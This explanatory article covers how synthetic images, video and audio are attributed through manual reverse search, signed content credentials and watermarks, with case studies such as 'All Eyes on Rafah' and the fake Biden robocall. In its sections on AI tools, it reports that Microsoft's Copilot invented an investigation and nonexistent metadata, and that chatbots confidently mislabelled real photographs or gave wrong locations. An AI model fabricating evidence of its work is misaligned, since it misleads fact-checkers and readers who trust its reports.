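# Manual provenance tracing, content credentials and watermarks: how well each attributes synthetic media

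## What it means to attribute a piece of media

Attributing an image, video or sound recording means saying where it came from. Fact-checkers do this when a picture of uncertain origin goes viral, and platforms do it when deciding how to label a post. Generative AI has made attribution harder, partly because so many files now mix real and synthetic material. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a video reaches a newsroom after passing through several accounts. A camera captured part of the scene, a model generated another part, someone replaced the soundtrack, and nothing in the file reliably records any of this.

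Three methods can help attribute a piece of media. An investigator can manually trace the file's history, or provenance, mainly by searching for earlier copies and comparing them by eye, which is called source matching. Software can check a content credential, a signed record attached to the file. A detector can look for a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI system has placed in the pixels or sound.

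European law now pushes companies toward credentials and watermarks. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before August 2026, the duty began on 2 December 2026, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) note in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. The Act does not prescribe a technique, but the accompanying code of practice asks companies that sign it to use at least two methods in most cases, including signed metadata and a hidden watermark, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary.

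### Four things an attribution can name

The question "Where did this come from?" is ambiguous, as an invented example shows. A photographer for a regional newspaper takes a picture of a flooded high street, and the paper publishes it online. A reader prompts an AI photo editor to add a row of abandoned ambulances to the picture. She sends the result to a friend, who posts it from an account with forty followers. An hour later, an account with half a million followers downloads the picture and uploads it again, and most people see that copy.

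The altered picture came from four places at once:

- Its **original** is the earlier file from which someone made the edited one: here, the newspaper's photograph.
- Its **tool** is the AI photo editor.
- Its **first publisher** is the account or site that posted the earliest known copy: the account with forty followers.
- Its **creator** is the person or group who generated or edited the file: the reader who typed the instruction.

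The large account is none of these, although most viewers would name it. The photographer took the original but did not create the altered file. The first publisher is only the earliest one known, so the answer can change if someone finds an older copy.

Not every file has all four. A picture generated from a text prompt alone has a tool and a creator but no original. A collage has several originals. The opening seconds, middle and soundtrack of a video may each have a different history, so an attribution may be correct for one part of the file and wrong for the rest.

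People can easily mistake a correct answer about one of the four for an answer about another. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists, warns against confusing the person who posted a file with the person who captured it. In its example, an eyewitness in Cairo records a video and sends it to a friend in Paris, who posts it. An investigator who stops at the posting account would look for the eyewitness in the wrong country. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about tools. Traces in a picture may point to a family of image generators, and a company's logs may narrow that down to one service and even one user account. But people share accounts, thieves take them over, and whoever generated a file may not have published it. Jia and colleagues advise stopping at the narrowest level that the evidence supports.

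### What each method examines

**Source matching** compares a file with earlier copies found online. The investigator uploads the picture to a reverse image search engine, which returns matching or similar images from its database, and then compares the results with the file. For a video, she takes still frames and searches for each one. In the flood example, a search would probably turn up the newspaper's photograph, which has no ambulances in it. The method works even if nobody prepared the file in advance, but it needs an earlier copy that is public and that the search engine has indexed.

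A content credential takes a little more explaining, because it combines three older ideas.

*Metadata* is information that travels with a file but is separate from the picture or sound itself, such as the date, camera model or location. Ordinary metadata is useful but weak evidence because anyone can edit it.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. With a cryptographic hash function, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check whether two files are identical.

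A *digital signature* is a value computed from some data and a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed the data and nobody has altered it since.

A **content credential** combines metadata about a file's origin and edits, a hash that ties the metadata to that file, and a signature over the whole. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body. According to C2PA's explainer, any change to the file or its record, however small, means the two no longer match. The signer is generally the camera, application or service that handled the file. The core standard does not cover the identity of the people involved, although extensions can, so a credential is better suited to providing evidence about tools than about creators.

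Software embeds a **watermark** by changing the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector reads it back. The information it carries (its payload) may only indicate which system made the content, or it may be an identifying number, which can lead to a provider's records without naming anybody. *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) reports that the two Windows programs hide a number issued by a Microsoft server in each locally generated picture. Only someone with access to a log of those numbers could trace one to a particular request. Logos and captions laid over a picture are visible watermarks, a different technique that is easy to remove or fake.

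A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's content, without adding anything to the file, and compares with a database of codes from known files. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it is designed to stay nearly the same after small changes, so the software can find near-copies as well as exact ones.

AI detectors estimate from statistical traces whether a file is synthetic. They do not usually establish where it came from, and they fall outside the three methods here, but they show why the *false-positive rate* matters for any automatic test. This is the share of files without some property that a test nevertheless flags as having it. Even a low rate can produce a lot of errors. In an example from Jia and colleagues, 1% of files are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 files, it flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and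 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 90 of the 189 flagged files, about 48%, are synthetic. The same arithmetic applies to a watermark detector that scans millions of uploads, few of which carry the mark.

### What happens to a file as it spreads

Few files reach a viewer exactly as the camera or model produced them. Six changes are common, and they do different kinds of damage.

| Change | What happens to the file | Stripping or laundering? |
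|---|---|---|
| Metadata removal | A platform or a user deletes the attached information; the picture stays the same | Stripping |
| Recompression | Software saves the file again, usually smaller; the data changes but the picture looks much the same | Stripping, if the software drops the metadata |
| Cropping | Someone cuts away part of the picture | Stripping, if the editor drops the metadata |
| Screenshot or re-filming | A device makes a new file from what appears on a screen | Stripping |
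| Local edit | Someone changes one area and leaves the rest | Laundering, if the result looks the same and loses its link to the source |
| Full re-rendering | Another AI model generates the whole picture again, closely resembling the old one | Laundering |

*Stripping* is the removal of attached metadata, on purpose or by accident. Accidental stripping is routine. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reports that some social media sites discard metadata during upload. A screenshot lacks the original's metadata because it is a new file. A credential can also become invalid while still attached. If somebody crops a picture in an editor that does not support credentials, the record may remain, but it describes the uncropped version and its hash no longer matches the picture.

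*Laundering* means passing content through another account, editor or AI model so that it looks the same but loses its link to its source. In the flood example, the large account laundered the picture by uploading it again under its own name. Full re-rendering replaces both the attached record and the pixels, which would contain any watermark.

Someone who takes a screenshot of a picture and posts it as her own has both stripped and laundered it. Motive does not decide which label applies, since the same recompression may come from a platform saving bandwidth or a forger hiding the file's origin. But motive does matter for testing. Jia and colleagues argue that a trial of ordinary handling measures whether evidence survives its expected route, while a trial against an attacker who knows how the detector works measures security, and that mixing the two gives a figure that measures neither.

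They also define a signal's durability in the ordinary case as the probability that a verifier can still recover it after a change drawn from those the file is likely to undergo in transit, given that the signal was readable beforehand. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal survives nine in ten such changes. Durability depends on the file's route as well as the method, so a credential could score well among newsrooms that preserve it and badly on a messaging app that does not. Durability does not measure correctness, since a watermark copied into an unrelated picture may survive and point to the wrong source.

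### No answer and a wrong answer

Attribution can fail by giving no answer or a wrong one. An investigator gets *no answer* when a search finds no earlier copy, the file has no credential, or a detector finds no watermark. She gets a *wrong answer*, or false match, when a method ties the file to a source it did not come from.

When an attribution method gives no answer, the file's origin remains unknown, and people tend to read too much into that result. A credential may be missing because the camera never issued one or because a platform stripped it. Jia and colleagues argue that treating these cases as the same creates false suspicion of honest files and gives dishonest people an easy excuse. C2PA similarly says in its explainer that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness solely by whether it has a credential.

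A wrong answer does more harm, because it attaches somebody else's history to the file and may well look convincing. Each of the methods can produce one:

- In source matching, an investigator might find a photograph of the same street during an earlier flood and take it for the original.
- With credentials, Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a screenshot of an AI-generated picture and signs the new file with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera captured it.
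- With watermarks, they note that an attacker may be able to lift the hidden pattern from one picture and insert it into another. This is difficult but possible, and the detector will then read a perfectly valid number that belongs to a different file.

A stricter detection threshold produces fewer false matches but more often returns no result. The right balance depends on how the result will be used. A weak match may be enough to help an investigator decide where to look next, but a public accusation needs much stronger support. For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show the general public only high-confidence results and give forensic specialists access to the rest.

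Two methods can give different results and both be right. If the flood picture still carried a trace of the newspaper's credential as well as the AI editor's watermark, the credential would identify the original and the watermark would identify the tool. The results conflict only when they concern the same target and the same part of the file.

### Provenance is not truth

Even a complete and correct attribution does not show whether a file is misleading. C2PA says of its own standard that provenance information alone cannot show that content is true, accurate or factual. A valid credential shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the signer should be believed.

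The simplest way to mislead with a genuine file is to change its context. Suppose someone posts the newspaper's unaltered flood photograph two years later, during a different storm, as a picture of that morning. The pixels are authentic and a credential from the camera would still validate, but the caption is false. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that legitimate content taken out of context can mislead people who trust it because it passed a technical check. Source matching is useful here because finding the two-year-old copy shows that the caption is false.

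Accurate provenance can also make a true picture look false. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool signs a truthful record that AI modified part of the image. If a website then reduces that record to an "AI-generated" label, viewers may dismiss a photograph of a real event. The proposed remedy is to show viewers which region changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version, so that they can judge whether the edit mattered.

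## Tracing an edited file back to its original by hand

Fact-checkers rely heavily on source matching. In *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024) gathered 1,676 images that fact-checking organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated. The published articles mention a reverse image search in 86% of cases and geolocation, which means using clues in a picture to work out where it was taken, in fewer than 2%.

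The investigator saves the best available copy of the suspect file, picks frames to search with, runs them through several search engines, sorts the matches by date, compares the most likely match with the file, and checks the place and time against independent evidence. She often goes back a step to search for a title or place name she found along the way.

### Saving a copy and choosing what to search for

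The investigator first saves the post, because it may disappear. Alex Mahadevan, in a 2026 guide that GIJN (the Global Investigative Journalism Network) republished, advises reporters to download the original file where they can, because a screen recording lowers the quality and strips the metadata. Archiving services such as the Wayback Machine can preserve the page around it. The saved copy shows what was online when the investigator looked, but not where the file came from. If she saved a poor-quality repost, she may later mistake compression damage for signs of editing.

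To trace a video, the investigator has to choose which still frames to search for. *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017), from the investigative group Bellingcat, recommends frames from the beginning or from key moments, as well as the thumbnails that the hosting site generates. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Seeing Is Not Believing* that Google Lens, Google's visual search tool, can match a frame that coincides with an indexed thumbnail or cover image, but that search engines do not reliably index frames from the middle of a video. A dull frame that the platform chose as a thumbnail may therefore work better than a striking one.

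With an edited file, it makes sense to search for the parts that the editor probably left alone. In the flooded high street example, the investigator would crop out the ambulances and search for the shop fronts. If she leaves the ambulances in, the engine may return only other copies of the fake. Yu and colleagues built the same rule into their search software, which leaves elements that look synthetic out of its queries. But the investigator has to guess which part is false before she has seen the original.

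### Searching several engines

Reverse image search engines use fingerprints of a picture's colours, shapes and textures (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, *Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025). Engines differ in what they have indexed and what they match well, and Google, Bing, Yandex and TinEye each have different strengths (Jhaveri, *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine*, 2026). The standard advice is to try several, but published fact-checks show little sign of it. In Tonglet and colleagues' collection, 36.7% of articles name Google's image search, 5.2% name Yandex and 3.8% name Bing.

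A match shows that the same picture, or a similar one, exists at another address, but the lack of a match shows very little because simple tricks defeat reverse image search. Bellingcat lists mirroring the video, zooming in, turning it black and white, and covering it with logos. Fakers used several of these tricks to pass off 2011 footage of an attack at Moscow's Domodedovo airport as footage of the airport attacks in Brussels and Istanbul. Typing "airport explosion" into a search engine found the old footage far faster than uploading screenshots. Bellingcat generally advises imagining what the faker would have typed when looking for material.

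### Finding the earliest upload

In June 2017 a YouTube channel called Action Tube, which collects other people's clips, posted a video supposedly showing a military convoy in Lithuania. The channel gave no source or filming date. Bellingcat entered the video's address into YouTube DataViewer, an Amnesty International tool that displays a video's exact upload time and thumbnails. None of the four thumbnails led straight to the source, but the third matched several unrelated YouTube pages. It had appeared among the suggested videos on those pages when Google saved copies of them.

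Bellingcat opened one of the saved copies and found the thumbnail with its title, which described a battle group's road march to Rukla, in Lithuania. Bellingcat searched for that title and found six uploads. The earliest was dated 18 June 2017, a day before Action Tube's. Its uploader had written articles about NATO activities in Europe for the US Army's website, so it was plausibly an official source that the others had copied.

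Sorting the six uploads by date established only which came first. The conclusion that it was the source rests partly on who uploaded it. If that person had deleted the video, the next oldest upload would have appeared first, and the dates would not have shown that an earlier one was missing.

For this reason the earliest copy found sets only an upper bound on the date of origin, meaning the latest date on which the file could have come into existence. If an investigator finds copies dated t₁, t₂, … tₙ, the true date of origin t₀ satisfies

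t₀ ≤ min(t₁, t₂, … tₙ).

Finding another copy can move the latest possible date for the original earlier but never later. The search doesn't show how much earlier the true date is.

Deletion and closed platforms can both cause a large gap. A picture that starts in a private group or messaging app doesn't appear in a public index until somebody reposts it. Jhaveri gets around some of these limits by building private search engines, for example over images scraped from Russian social media sites, but these cover only material the investigator has already collected.

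Reverse image search can give a seriously misleading upper bound on a video's date if the original isn't indexed. Bellingcat describes a clip of a 2012 Russian military exercise that was presented as Ukrainian soldiers fighting near Svitlodarsk, in eastern Ukraine, in December 2016. The fake had more than 45,000 views. A search on its thumbnails returned pages almost all from around December 2016, and even a search combining a screenshot with the original video's exact title returned only the fake. A soldier laughing in the middle of the supposed battle gave it away. Anyone who followed up that clue and searched for the Russian words for "training exercises" and "night" would have found the original as the first result. December 2016 was therefore a correct upper bound on the footage's date, but about four years too late.

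TinEye's *Can I sort my results?* explains that the "oldest" setting orders matches by when TinEye's crawler found them, and that the company does not know when an image first appeared on a page. Another TinEye help page gives the example of a photograph taken on 21 July 2008 whose oldest match dates from 31 October 2009. The oldest match still shows that an image existed by that date, but the image may be older.

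A date that is too early is worse, because the inequality then fails. A publisher can add a new picture to an old article, and a faker can print any timestamp on a video. Google's *Learn more about an image* describes a feature that lists early uses of a picture, but the list can include pages that carried only a similar one. The investigator therefore has to open the old page and confirm that it shows the same picture. A date recorded by a crawler or web archive is also safer to use than one supplied by the publisher.

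### Comparing the two files

The oldest match is only a candidate for the original, because a search engine may well index a fake before the genuine picture. To test the candidate, the investigator aligns the two files on fixed features, such as rooflines and kerbs, and compares them region by region. Differences in size, crop or compression usually come from ordinary handling. A change of content in only one area, such as ambulances that appear in just one version, suggests an edit.

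An investigator who finds two versions of a picture, one with ambulances and one without, still has to decide which came first, since somebody could have added the ambulances or removed them. The wider and sharper version is usually nearer the source, because cropping and recompression discard information. This is less reliable now that AI editors can extend a picture's edges and invent fine detail. A dated copy or a second photograph of the scene is better evidence.

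With video, the comparison has to include the order of the shots and anything left out, because every frame may be genuine. In one of Yu and colleagues' test cases, an editor rearranged a comparison of power tools so that the weaker brand appeared to win. The AI system looking for the manipulation found the correct source video but then stopped, wrongly identifying misleading subtitles as the manipulation.

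Choosing the wrong candidate produces a false match. Yu and colleagues show this with a first-aid training video in which they had used AI to replace the faces of three instructors. With six rounds of searching, an AI model using their software compared the fake with its true source and identified all three replacements. With eight rounds, it also found a tutorial from a different organisation, reported differences in branding and technique as proof of forgery, and identified only one of the three replacements. A person could make the same mistake with two videos of similar scenes.

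### Confirming the place and time

The last step is to test the result against evidence that does not depend on uploaders' claims. Mahadevan's guide recommends comparing buildings and terrain with current and historical satellite images in Google Earth Pro, checking shop fronts and road markings in Google Street View, and estimating the time of day with SunCalc, which relates shadows to the sun's position.

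Bellingcat gives an example from September 2016, when police in Linden, New Jersey, arrested a man suspected of several bombings. One photograph of the arrest showed part of an advertisement with the digits 8211 and the letter fragments "-ARS" and "-ODY". A search for a local phone number ending in 8211 led to Fernando's Auto Sales & Body Work, and Street View confirmed the address. A witness's video of the scene showed a sign for Bower Street, which crosses the same road.

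Other footage can also establish the order of events. Journalists at the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, investigating two killings by federal officers in Minneapolis, lined up clips from different cameras by matching the spikes that gunshots made in the audio. In one case they followed an officer between videos by his haircut, but because they lost sight of him for a few frames, they did not report that he had left the scene.

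Physical details in a picture can show the earliest date it could have been taken, which a search cannot. If a building in the picture opened in 2014, the picture was taken that year or later. A building that has since burned down gives a latest date instead. Three staff members of the human rights group WITNESS tested this kind of clue in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* (OSINT is open-source intelligence, or investigation from public material). They used AI to restore a burned-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, and stamped the picture 15 October 2025, three months after the fire. Google's chatbot Gemini accepted the date, citing the shadows and street activity. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the building still looked like that.

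Confirming the location does not prove that the footage is genuine, as WITNESS also stresses. Generative tools can add or remove objects in a real scene while leaving its landmarks intact. Even with ambulances added, the flooded high street would match Street View.

### A video from "London"

*From London to Java* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a case from September 2025 in which the search stalled halfway. A video posted on X, with a caption placing it in London, showed a crowd of women in niqabs walking past a tall brick wall. The background contained few clues beyond the end of the wall, some trees and a few blurry buildings.

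A reverse search through Google led Full Fact to a TikTok video tagged with the name of an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. The tag was a useful lead but weak evidence against the X caption, because a TikTok user can choose a location tag as freely as an X user can write a caption.

The fact-checkers then found a Facebook compilation of similar clips, apparently from the same area, in which a sign and some buildings were easier to see. They gave ChatGPT stills from it and the possible location, and asked for coordinates. The coordinates led to a Street View match with the gates of the school's dormitories. But that was the location of a different clip in the compilation, and nothing nearby matched the video they were checking. Neither ChatGPT nor the other AI models they tried could locate that video.

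They went back to the few features they had: a wall with an angled entrance, a row of trees, a street that seemed fairly straight and, in better copies of footage from the same spot, a tiled building with green lintels over its windows. They compared these with satellite images of Temboro and found a candidate street on the east side of the school campus. Street View showed a perfect match after hours of work.

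The investigation established where the camera had stood, which was enough to show that the caption was false without identifying the first publisher or the creator. ChatGPT helped, but its coordinates were correct for a different clip, so they would have misled anyone who relied on them alone.

### Files that have no original

A wholly generated picture has no original to find. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of the images and videos in fact-checked claims, found that fact-checkers showed readers the unaltered version of manipulated images less and less often, and that the decline steepened in 2023 as AI-generated images became more common. The survey suggests that the lack of originals may be part of the reason.

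Searching for a generated picture can still be worthwhile, because it may lead to the first publisher, whose caption might explain the picture. Tonglet and colleagues note that a fake used maliciously may have started as an artist's harmless work.

AI tools sometimes treat a failed search as evidence that an image is fake. In the CJR article, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center describe asking chatbots about genuine press photographs. GPT-5 declared a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it had found no copy in reputable news outlets. Every model they tested mislabelled at least one real photograph as AI-generated.

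AI models can also supply a location for a scene that never existed. When WITNESS gave ChatGPT a generated video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, it returned the coordinates of two real crossings.

### How often the search succeeds

No study appears to have measured how accurately working fact-checkers trace files to their originals. Tonglet and colleagues assume that human performance on their images is close to 100%, because the correct answers come from the fact-checkers' own articles. That assumption is circular, since fact-checkers are unlikely to have published articles on cases they couldn't solve. *AMMeBa* found direct signs of this problem. Among fact-checks of images, the share that mentions a reverse search and the share that mentions a successful one are almost identical over time, which the survey attributes to fact-checkers leaving out failed searches.

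Tonglet and colleagues submitted the most recent 30% of their images to Google's search engine. Among those with a known earlier copy, it returned usable pages containing a full or partial match for 66.2%. A person with a browser would probably do better, because the researchers' software used a single engine and generally could not read social media posts. But a matching page may not contain the original. For manipulated images, the researchers took the oldest result as the unaltered version. They found a candidate for 58 images, but this barely improved their system's answers, partly because the search results often lacked the true original.

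*Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) reports a similar figure of about 70% for a collection of news photographs that had all appeared in the press. Reverse search rarely returned anything useful for a second collection, Remiss, perhaps because mainstream outlets had never published the images.

Video is harder to trace. Yu and colleagues made 222 manipulated videos from public YouTube footage and submitted 16 frames from each to Google Lens. The true source appeared among the results, up to 160 per video, for only 26% of the videos. They also tested AI models that watched the video, wrote text queries and examined at most six candidates, and several did better than Google Lens. GPT-5.5 found the source for 60% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 54%, although the weakest model found it for 23%. Text queries have an advantage here because YouTube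 videos have titles and descriptions, which a clip from a private chat would lack.

The same study includes the nearest thing to a test of human source matching. Three computer scientists with video-editing experience examined 54 of the videos, with web search allowed. Each video contained three to five false points, and the participants identified all of them in 37% of the videos. GPT-5.5 managed 43% on the full set. The share of individual false points that each identified varied sharply with the type of edit:

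| Type of manipulation | People (54 videos) | GPT-5.5 (222 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated faces, objects or scenes added to real footage | 65% | 11–17% |
| One real video cut or reordered | 62% | 55–74% |
| Several real videos spliced together | 48% | 82–99% |

The ranges cover three subtypes in each row. The model did poorly in the first row partly because the researchers kept only AI-altered videos that GPT-5.5 and one other model had failed to detect visually. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, so their 37% is a rough guide at best.

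Data on how long tracing takes is even scarcer. Bellingcat estimates that the Linden check should take little more than five minutes for someone who knows what to look for, while Full Fact reports that the Java video took hours. Both are single cases chosen as examples, and nobody seems to have timed a representative sample.

### How well AI models locate a scene

Full Fact's experience with ChatGPT raises the question of how much chatbots can help when reverse search fails. The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists and asked for the place, date and photographer, all of which a fact-checker could have found fairly quickly by following links from a reverse search. Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) were right on all three. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

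Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of matching the image itself. This can produce false matches. A version of ChatGPT attributed a photograph of a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco to the shelling of Ukraine, because the same description fits both. Microsoft's Copilot invented an investigation, including metadata that the file did not contain, and credited the picture to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

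Bellingcat tested only geolocation, using its staff's own holiday photographs. The first round, in June 2025, comprised 500 trials on 25 pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Google Lens beat most of the other models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's report, describes a second round two months later with 20 of the pictures. Google's AI Mode won, and it was the only model to place a Dutch beach hotel in the right town. GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor and put the hotel in France. Most models gave at least one confident but wrong answer. Later chatbots may well do better than these 2025 ones, but GPT-5's decline is a reason to test each version before relying on it.

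*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. Three champion players named the right country 90% to 97% of the time, and the best AI model did so 91% of the time. Naming a country is much easier than finding a street, and the players could use clues peculiar to the game, such as the car that took the pictures.

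The models were weaker at explaining their answers. On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement with an expert's list of clues, the players averaged 57 against one another and the best model scored 44. Some small open models scored only slightly better than a program that knew the location but never saw the picture and made up its evidence. This matters to fact-checkers because readers can check a road sign or a roof tile themselves but have to take a bare location on trust.

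*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten AI models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in under-represented areas, and that they succeeded mainly on urban, street-level scenes with recognisable landmarks. Much of the footage that reverse search can't trace, such as the Temboro footage of a wall and trees, has no such landmarks.

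## From the first upload to the person who made it

A successful search finds an original and the account that posted the earliest known copy, but neither identifies the creator. In the flooded high street example, the account with forty followers belongs to a friend of the woman who added the ambulances, and the friend may not know the picture is fake. Other first publishers copy a file from a private chat or take money to post it. Some are fictitious people invented by whoever made the file.

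To identify the creator from the account, an investigator needs evidence linking a person to the making of the file. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, by how hard they are to fake and how directly they point to a person.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | The account often posts work of this kind and had this file early | Operators can buy old accounts and fill them with suitable posts |
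| Working files or prompt screenshots | The person has an uncropped version, earlier drafts or the prompt behind the picture | Anyone can forge a screenshot, and AI tools can produce plausible drafts |
| Admission | The person says they made the file and can explain how | People claim popular work that is not theirs and deny work that could get them into trouble |
| Payment or service records | Somebody paid for the file, or a company's log ties it to a user account | Several people may share an account, or a thief may control it |
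| Records obtained by legal order | Emails, payments and logs from several parties, who risk penalties if they falsify them | The records may be incomplete, and the public may never see them |

The last two rows often contain the same documents. With a legal order, investigators choose what to ask for and can compare one party's copy of an email with another's, whereas someone who volunteers evidence can leave things out. An admission ranks higher if it exposes the speaker to punishment or includes an unpublished detail that turns out to be right, and lower if the file is popular and the speaker wants the credit.

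### "All Eyes on Rafah"

On 26 May 2024 an Israeli airstrike killed dozens of civilians in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The next day an AI-generated picture began to spread on Instagram. It showed rows of tents below snow-capped mountains, with white tents in the middle spelling "All eyes on Rafah". A Malaysian user, shahv4012, had posted it as a template, which others could easily share. By 31 May more than 47 million accounts had shared it, according to DW's *All eyes on Rafah* (2024). The Conversation and 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah's Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine* described this user as the picture's creator.

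Another 404 Media article, *Viral 'All Eyes on Rafah' Image Came From Facebook Group*, traced the picture further back. A different person had posted a version in February to a Facebook group for Malaysians who make AI images. That version had visible watermarks with the artist's name and a notice that AI had generated it.

Allyn, a reporter at the US broadcaster NPR, found the same post and then the two people involved. *2 artists claim credit for 'All eyes on Rafah'* describes how Allyn came across the group while searching online, then talked for days over WhatsApp with the woman who had posted the picture. She was Zila AbKa, a science teacher on Borneo, whom the Malaysian press had already named on 31 May (Selvam 2024, *Malaysian woman behind viral 'All Eyes on Rafah' AI image*). The fullest account is the NPR story that Michigan Public published as *'All eyes on Rafah' is the Internet's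 most viral AI image*. AbKa said she had typed a prompt into Microsoft's Image Creator, added the two visible watermarks herself, and posted the result on 14 February to the group, Prompters Malaya, which has about 250,000 members.

The viral version lacked both of her marks. It was vertical and showed the camp from higher up, with mountains and long shadows that were not in her picture. It also had a new visible watermark, the handle of a photography account belonging to Amirul Shah, the 21-year-old student in Kuala Lumpur behind shahv4012.

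AbKa believes that Shah cropped her picture just above her watermarks and then used an AI tool to extend the background. She tried this on her own copy and got a strikingly similar result. Her test shows that the viral picture could have been made this way, but not that Shah did it. He denies copying her and told NPR that he had not seen her picture before making his own. He said he had been trying out an AI image generator, probably Image Creator, though he could not remember which one.

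The evidence against Shah's account is strong. The size of the words, the position of each letter and the tents beside them are identical in the two pictures, and technologists told NPR that a generator is extremely unlikely to produce the same image twice. All the AI experts Allyn consulted thought Shah had copied AbKa's picture. NPR also tried dozens of times to make something close to the viral picture in Image Creator and failed, and the tool usually misspelled the slogan. This test adds little, since AbKa herself might not be able to regenerate her picture. The matching letters are much stronger evidence, as is the publication of her version more than three months before his.

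Part of the disagreement comes from asking who made "the image" when there are two files. AbKa's picture is the original, and the viral file is an extended version of it. AbKa's theory is that Shah extended it. If so, Shah could truthfully say that he made the version millions of people shared, but not that he made it from scratch.

Service records would probably settle the rest. A Microsoft log entry from 14 February or earlier, with AbKa's prompt and the resulting picture, would confirm that she generated the original. An entry showing that the generator gave Shah the tents and lettering would refute the case against him. A record from an editing tool showing that he had uploaded a cropped copy of AbKa's picture would prove her theory. NPR's story cites no such records from either person, and nobody has had much reason to demand them. The US Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to protect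 AI-generated images because they lack human authorship, which leaves little to sue over. AbKa said that if the aim was to spread awareness, she ought to thank the person who made the viral version. Shah blocked NPR's reporter when pressed about AbKa's claim.

### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in a voice resembling President Joe Biden's. It urged them to save their votes for November. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the case in detail.

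The caller ID pointed to the wrong person. The number belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group encouraging voters to write in Biden's name, the opposite of what the message asked. The real sender, political consultant Steve Kramer, later told investigators that he chose the number after finding the treasurer in federal campaign filings. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer.

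Investigators found Kramer through the phone companies. Each company that handles a call knows which customer or company passed it on, so investigators can trace the call to its source by asking each company in turn, even if the displayed number is false. With help from an industry call-tracing consortium, the FCC identified Lingo Telecom as the first provider for a number of the calls. Lingo said the calls had come from Life Corp. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a business under the same ownership, which had placed 9,581 calls for its client, Kramer. The consortium answered its subpoena ten days after the calls, and Life answered a week later.

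These records led to the sender, who had not generated the voice. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording and concluded that it came from a text-to-speech engine made by ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices. On 23 February, NBC News published an interview with a New Orleans magician who said that a Democratic operative had paid him to make the recording and that he had used ElevenLabs. His account supports Pindrop's conclusion, but one confirmed case is weak evidence of how often such analyses are right.

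The FCC could compel evidence that neither Pindrop nor NBC could have obtained unaided. The emails it subpoenaed show that Kramer sent the magician a script at 8:57 on the morning before the calls and that two versions of the recording came back at 10:13. Payment records show a $150 payment from Kramer's father through the app Venmo. The FCC's copy is a screenshot, and its file name suggests it was taken the day before NBC's story came out. A screenshot alone would be weak evidence, but Kramer confirmed the payment in a recorded interview with investigators.

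Three parties made the finished message. Kramer wrote the script, including "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, and the magician generated the voice. Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence, in a different voice, telling people which number to call to opt out. "Creator" could mean the magician, who operated the tool, or Kramer, who was responsible for the message. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo separately agreed to pay $1 million.

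Kramer admitted organising the calls but said he did so to show the dangers of AI in political campaigns, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). The FCC concluded that he had intended to defraud and cause harm. An admission can be good evidence of what someone did but poor evidence of why, since the speaker has an interest in claiming a respectable motive.

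### Storm-1516 and its invented witnesses

Kramer hid behind one real person's phone number, while the people running Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation active since at least August 2023, hide behind invented witnesses, journalists and news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, examined 77 cases in a May 2025 report for the SGDSN, the French government's secretariat for defence and national security.

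In 45 of the 77 operations, the operators first released their material through a throwaway account, often in the name of a supposed whistleblower. The material included forged documents and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). VIGINUM thinks the operators recruited people to read a voice-over, play the whistleblower or act out a scene in more than half of the operations.

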